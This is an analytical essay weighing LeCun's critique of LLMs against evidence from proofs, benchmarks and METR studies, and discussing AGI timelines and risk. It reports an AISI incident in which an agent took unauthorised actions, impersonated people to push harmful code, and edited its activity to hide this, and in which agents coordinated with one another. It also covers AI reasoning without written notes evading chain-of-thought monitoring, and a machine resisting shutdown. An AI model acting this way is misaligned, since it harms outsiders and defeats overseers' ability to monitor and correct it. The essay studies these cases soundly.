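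The physicist and Google researcher Adam Brown argued for continued scaling in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported. Brown compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule, applied long enough, produces complicated abilities. He cited models that had solved Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and studies that found arithmetic pathways no one had programmed into the networks. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun replied with his usual argument about the physical world, which did not address mathematics. The proofs of 2026 support Brown's forecast for mathematics, but they are weaker evidence for scaling alone, since developers had also added reinforcement learning and tools.

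In the September 2026 keynote that 雷峰网 published, LeCun said that no reasoning or thinking takes place inside the network when it produces a token. On this view, LLMs write long chains of thought to make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested how hard a problem models can solve without writing any working. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The main finding of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is that the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

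In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to solve problems without written notes closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This counts against LeCun's claim that scaling up pretraining would not produce reasoning. The computation per token is still fixed, so he can reply that a fixed number of layers cannot carry out an open-ended search. But most people would say that a network that solves a 40-minute problem without notes is reasoning.

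### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known mathematical argument is that long answers are bound to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token, e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
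| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula implies that a long enough answer will almost certainly fail, however small e is. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that an answer never recovers from an error. LeCun told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption", but that caveat does not appear beside the formula on his Harvard slides.

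The assumption about recovery matters most for reasoning models, which can go back and correct a wrong step. If e is 0.01 but the model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate is 0.0001, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 0.004% to 90%.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a clear case of recovery. An employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a function describing the distribution of prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Other copies then looked for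 counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch.

The two attempts took 31 million tokens. Even at one error per million tokens, LeCun's formula would give them about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of avoiding a fatal mistake. Claude made hundreds of mistakes, but they did no harm because it discarded the bad ideas. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself in 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs, as Williams reports.

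LeCun said the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign", and he could count Lean as part of that redesign. That is reasonable for the November proof, since few fields have an exact checker like Lean. But in August, other copies of the same model did much of the checking, so a good deal of error correction is possible without a new kind of network.

A version of his formula does roughly predict the success rates of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data fit the rule P(success) = 2^(−t/T), where t is the time a person would need and T is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds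 on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with human working time in place of tokens, and it holds approximately even though agents can check their work. Ord also noted that people's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

But the half-life has grown quickly. METR estimated it at 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The range for the later estimate was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because few of METR's test tasks were long enough. An exponential decline is a serious limit only if the error rate stays constant, and it fell by a factor of roughly 15 in those eleven months.

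### Planning

LeCun's Harvard slide headed "no planning!" cites a 2022 paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, whose tests became the benchmark PlanBench. In its main test, a model receives a description of some stacked blocks and a target arrangement, and must list moves that lead from one to the other, which software then checks. GPT-4 solved about 34% of these problems. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, the group changed only the words, so that picking up a block became "attacking" it. Ordinary LLMs then solved fewer than 5%, which suggests they had relied on familiar descriptions of blocks rather than working out the moves.

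In September 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 moves. A year later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Disguising the words still lowered the LLMs' scores, but less than it had for earlier models. LeCun's slide fairly summarized the models of its time, but reasoning models have since made it out of date.

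*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 study by Apple researchers, seemed to restore LeCun's case. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. According to Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Claude scored under 80% with seven discs and almost zero with eight. Iman Mirzadeh, the study's co-lead author, told Marcus that giving the models the solution algorithm did not help.

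Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255. If small, independent errors were the only problem, a model with 80% accuracy on seven discs should have scored about 64% on eight, so something else went wrong too. Alex Lawsen argued in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the largest puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give, and that models sometimes cut their lists short on purpose. He also showed that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked the models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote a correct one.

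Marcus acknowledged another objection, that many people also fail with eight discs, but answered that people invented computers to do such things reliably. That is a good reason to want reliable machines but a weak argument that LLMs cannot plan, since someone who already has the algorithm doesn't need to work out a plan. The puzzle mostly measures whether a model can carry out hundreds of tedious steps without a mistake.

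The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video animation, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Agents still fail on most projects, but the improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs cannot organise a long series of actions.

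LeCun could still deny that this is planning. In his sense, a planner predicts the results of possible actions before it takes any of them. A coding agent can often run a program, read the error message and try again, so it uses the real computer instead of a model of it. This works when mistakes do little harm, but it would be a poor way to drive a car or transfer money. LeCun told Gamble that he does not understand how people can think of building agents that cannot predict what their actions will do, and that LLMs are "completely incapable of doing this".

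The word "completely" goes too far, because an agent that writes in its chain of thought that deleting a file will break a program, and then leaves the file alone, has predicted a consequence and acted on the prediction. Success on projects that allow repeated attempts does not show how reliably agents make such predictions. A fair test would give them actions they cannot undo and measure how often they foresee the results.

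LeCun's position in 2024 was in some ways more generous to LLMs. He told Fridman that most people learn their high-level plans from others, and that an LLM could learn to plan a trip from New York to Paris down to the level where the steps can no longer be described in words. Claude made a hierarchical plan of this sort when it divided a mathematical problem among 60 copies of itself. But LeCun denied that words could describe how to get up from a chair, and tests of office work or mathematics provide no evidence about that claim.

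### Memory

An LLM system can hold information in four ways, and LeCun's criticism does not apply equally to all of them. The parameters contain what the model learned in training. This knowledge lasts, but it normally stops growing once the model is released. The context window, the text that the model can read at one time, takes in new information immediately but loses it when the session ends. Developers can also save notes outside the model and use software to retrieve the relevant ones later, or they can change the parameters after release so that the model learns from experience.

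Context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to a million or more, though a model may overlook things in a long text. Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in the Middle* that the LLMs of the time used information best when it came near the beginning or end of the text. Claude's work in August 2026 is better evidence of what current systems can do. The project used 31 million tokens, far more than one window could hold, so copies of Claude had to pass on what mattered in messages and files. This kept the project going for a day and a half, but it does not show that the model would remember it a month later.

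Stored notes come closest to what LeCun asked for at Harvard. A common method represents the meaning of each note as a list of numbers and fetches the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the current question. This is an associative memory in the ordinary sense, and it lasts as long as the files do. Early versions were unreliable. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) tested chat assistants on facts spread over many past conversations and found that accuracy dropped by about 30%. Such a system is still a counterexample to the claim that nothing built on an LLM can have persistent memory. LeCun can reply that the memory is in the added software, but his own design also puts memory in a separate module.

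Notes work better for facts than for skills. An assistant can note that a customer is allergic to nuts, but a page of advice will not make it a good negotiator. In his September keynote, LeCun proposed judging intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. By that standard, learning after release is the most important kind of memory, and LLMs are weakest at it.

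Researchers at MIT tried one approach in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. It then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem in neural networks, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material into the training, but every update then takes more computation.

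The lack of persistent memory is the part of LeCun's list that has held up best for LLMs on their own, but it does not yet favour his alternative. None of the JEPA systems in the previous section has shown that it can learn something on one day and use it weeks later. A robot that remembers only its last few frames has less persistent memory than a chatbot with access to saved notes.

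## What the claim implies for AGI timelines and catastrophic risk

LeCun concludes from his list of missing abilities that human-level AI is still a long way off and that present systems cannot cause a catastrophe. Each conclusion also depends on further premises, which someone could reject while accepting everything he says about LLMs.

### From missing abilities to a forecast

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He argued that it needs all four abilities and that larger LLMs will not acquire them. Researchers would therefore have to develop new techniques for each one, such as learning from video how the world works, and then combine them in a system that can adapt to many kinds of task. He expects them to run into problems that nobody has yet noticed. He also expects machines to have every characteristic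 of human intelligence at the level of a cat or a parrot before they reach human level, so he does not think AGI will arrive on a single day.

Within months, LeCun lowered his minimum forecast for human-level AI from ten years to several. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take "several years if not a decade", and that this did not mean he disagreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had talked of a few thousand days. He added that it could take much longer.

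At Davos in January 2026, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, separately said that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). LeCun called for a new approach in a lecture at Brown University that April (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Hassabis has nonetheless given AGI roughly an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade, so people who agree that LLMs lack something can still disagree by many years about how long it will take to find.

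Some of the obstacles LeCun named in 2024 have since shrunk. He told Fridman there was "zero demonstration" of hierarchical planning in which the system had learned the levels itself. H-JEPA demonstrated this in simulation two and a half years later. He also estimated that matching a human brain would take 100,000 to a million graphics processors. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 at one site by the end of 2024, so the lower figure is no longer an obstacle. But nobody has built the cat-level machine he expects to come first.

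LeCun avoids the term AGI because, as Language Log quotes him, "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills and the ability to learn new ones efficiently, and that no single scale can rank people against orangutans. In July 2026 he and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argued over whether AI had already passed AGI. If LeCun is right about intelligence, that question has no single answer, since current models can prove famous conjectures but no robot can reliably clear a dinner table. His own forecasts would then have the same problem, because "human-level AI in a decade" is hard to check unless he says which skills count.

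### If language models speed up the research

LeCun's forecast assumes that people will look for the missing ideas at roughly the usual pace. Yet he grants that LLMs are good at code and mathematics, which make up much of the work of AI research, so they could help researchers build a world model even if they lack one themselves.

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index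 had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people, less than a year away.

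The estimate is less certain than the headline implies. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The bigger limitation for LeCun's forecast is that METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic is getting faster at improving LLMs on those tasks, but if LLMs are an off-ramp, as LeCun says, this may not bring AGI closer.

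METR's next study, published on 20 November, tested the kind of judgement needed to find a new research direction. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. LeCun can reasonably say that a new architecture depends on choosing the right idea, and that research ideas cannot be checked automatically the way proofs can.

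Models could shorten the search without having good judgement, however. Suppose that a fraction f of the time a project takes goes into work that AI can do s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding and analysis take 60% of research time and AI does them five times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.12), or about 1.9. A decade of research would take a little over five years. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the rest would still take four years. These numbers are illustrative, and the fraction may be lower for LeCun's programme because writing code faster doesn't make physical experiments with robots run faster. But the calculation holds even if LLMs never acquire the four abilities LeCun says they lack, so anyone who infers from their absence that AGI is far off also has to argue that AI will speed up only a small share of the research,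 or speed it up only slightly.

### Whether present systems are harmless

Only one of LeCun's several arguments against catastrophic risk comes from his list of what he says language models lack. In his debate with Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he said that AI becomes dangerous only when it is autonomous, and that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they cannot plan intelligently. Brown was more worried that AI systems would develop goals of their own and deceive people.

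LeCun's fellow Turing laureates also disagree with him. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton argues that a network cannot predict the next word so well without understanding the text, so he rejects both LeCun's description of LLMs and the reassurance LeCun takes from it. Bengio founded the research organisation LawZero in 2025, citing signs of deception and self-preservation in leading models.

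A test in July 2026 gave them a concrete case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute set AI agents a computer-security challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

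AISI had made this easier than it would be in ordinary use by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' misuse filters and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. AISI also could not be sure when the agent thought the people were real. A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), makes it less convincing that the agent attacked because it thought they were not. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

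Whether this was planning in LeCun's sense hardly matters for safety. Either LLMs can plan better than he says, or a system can keep up a deception over many steps without planning. In both cases, LLMs can act harmfully without first gaining the four abilities he says they lack. But LeCun's claim was about existential threats, and an attempt that one careful maintainer stopped is far from that. The test counts against the claim that LLMs cannot act harmfully on their own, which is what many people would take his argument to mean, but it does not refute his narrower claim.

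LeCun's case against catastrophic risk also depends more on that narrower claim than his later arguments suggest. He told Fridman that people who call LLMs uncontrollable are right, and that guardrail objectives will solve the problem in a different kind of system. Companies are selling LLM agents now, and by his own account their limited capability is what protects people from them.

### Gradual progress and the wish to dominate

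LeCun compares AI safety with the development of the turbojet. Engineers made jet engines safe through decades of refinement rather than by discovering a general principle, and two engines can now carry an airliner halfway round the world. He expects AI to improve in the same way, and told Fridman it is "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

AISI's response to the July test fits this picture fairly well. Its security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour, and AISI then tightened its controls. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and AISI admits it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Turbojet engineers also had decades, whereas a developer whose models improve twice as fast has about half as long to correct each generation before the next. The agent also edited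 its earlier activity to cover up its faults, which a jet engine does not do.

LeCun argues that well-behaved AI systems will police a rogue one, since no developer will stay far ahead for long. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The agents all had the same task, so the test provides little evidence about how an AI built to catch others would behave. But it does show that separate AI systems will sometimes help one another, and LeCun's argument assumes that the policing systems won't help a rogue one.

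He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He says chimpanzees and wolves have that wish because they are social species, while orangutans are nearly as clever as people and do not have it, and that machines would have it only if someone built it in. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks cleverer beings always take over, but it does not answer Stuart Russell. In a 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun (cited in the comments on the LessWrong post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*), Russell argued that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it that goal without safeguards.

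AISI's explanation of its own incident is closer to Russell's. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It did so because it was trying to finish a hard task, which required no desire for power.

### Whether guardrails would hold

LeCun's reply to Russell therefore depends on the safeguards. A guardrail objective works by raising the predicted cost of harmful plans. In a simple version, the cost of a plan is

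C = T + wH

where T is the time the task takes, H is the predicted probability of harm and w is the weight on avoiding it. Suppose that a household robot can carry a pan past a child in 10 seconds, with a 2% chance of burning the child, or go round in 15 seconds with no risk. If w is 100, the short route costs 12 and the long one 15, so the robot goes past the child. If w is 1,000, the short route costs 30 and the robot goes round. But if the world model wrongly puts the risk at 0.1%, the short route costs only 11, and the robot takes it despite the heavier weight.

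The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued on LessWrong that nobody knows how to write objectives that stay safe when a powerful system optimises them, and that LeCun's design leaves this problem unsolved. A planner searches for the plans that score best, so it also finds plans that score well by mistake. If the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans and the planner considers ten of them, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. With 1,000, the chance is 99.996%. This calculation applies LeCun's argument about compounding errors to his own design, and it has the same weakness of assuming that mistakes are independent. The planner will also choose a dangerous plan only if it scores better than the safe ones. But dangerous plans are often shortcuts, and a better planner considers more of them.

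A second difficulty comes from JEPA, because a guardrail can penalise harm to a person only if the representation includes the person. In one H-JEPA test, the network's representation left out even the robot's own arm. One commenter on *Safety Implications* similarly objected that a learned world model may be a shifting, unreadable mess, making it hard to identify anything in it reliably, including human beings. The commenter also called the design a utility maximiser, a system that always seeks the highest score, and said such systems are dangerous by default. Another replied that the configurator keeps changing the costs, so the system has no single goal to maximise. Changing goals would not help much if each temporary goal was unsafe.

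According to the post, an advantage of LeCun's design is that the system makes an explicit plan before it acts, so people who could read its predictions could reject a plan that led to disaster. An LLM agent's chain of thought allows a similar check, but a less reliable one. However, the post does not settle how separate the modules would stay. If engineers train them together, the world model may start to influence the choice of action, and the plan would no longer explain everything the system does.

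LeCun told Fridman that guardrails would come with no mathematical proof of safety, that systems would sometimes do unexpected things, and that engineers would then correct them. His main disagreement with Byrnes is about whether engineers will always have the chance to make the correction. They will with a robot carrying a pan, but a system that can foresee a correction might try to prevent it if it would interfere with the system's goal. Russell's coffee machine illustrates this worry, and the turbojet analogy doesn't address it.

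Hinton has moved closer to LeCun on how to reduce the risk. In August 2025 he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, and LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. Bengio instead wants a system that models the world and answers questions but has no goals, which would amount to keeping LeCun's world model and leaving out the actor.

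### What each conclusion needs

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the four-part claim |
|---|---|
| Scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level AI | Human-level AI requires all four abilities |
| Human-level AI is many years away | The missing ideas are hard to find and combine, even with LLMs helping |
| Present LLMs cannot cause a catastrophe | Every route to catastrophe requires an ability that LLMs lack, even if people supply the plan |
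| Future AI will be safe | People can correct mistakes in time, and guardrails hold under strong optimisation |

The third row includes misuse, where a person does the planning, and LeCun answers that concern separately. He told Fridman that studies so far suggested LLMs gave would-be makers of biological weapons no more help than a search engine, and that laboratory work is much harder than following instructions. That finding applies to the models of 2024, and researchers have to retest it on each new generation.

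Byrnes accepts much of the claim and fears AI anyway. He doubts that LLMs will lead to human-level AI and expects the danger to come from a later, more brain-like design. He sees the capabilities on LeCun's list as the ones a dangerous system still needs, and AMI Labs is trying to build them.

Someone can also reject the claim and think that present systems are fairly safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who shares that view can believe that LLMs reason and plan well, and base the case for safety on testing and monitoring rather than on the models' limitations.
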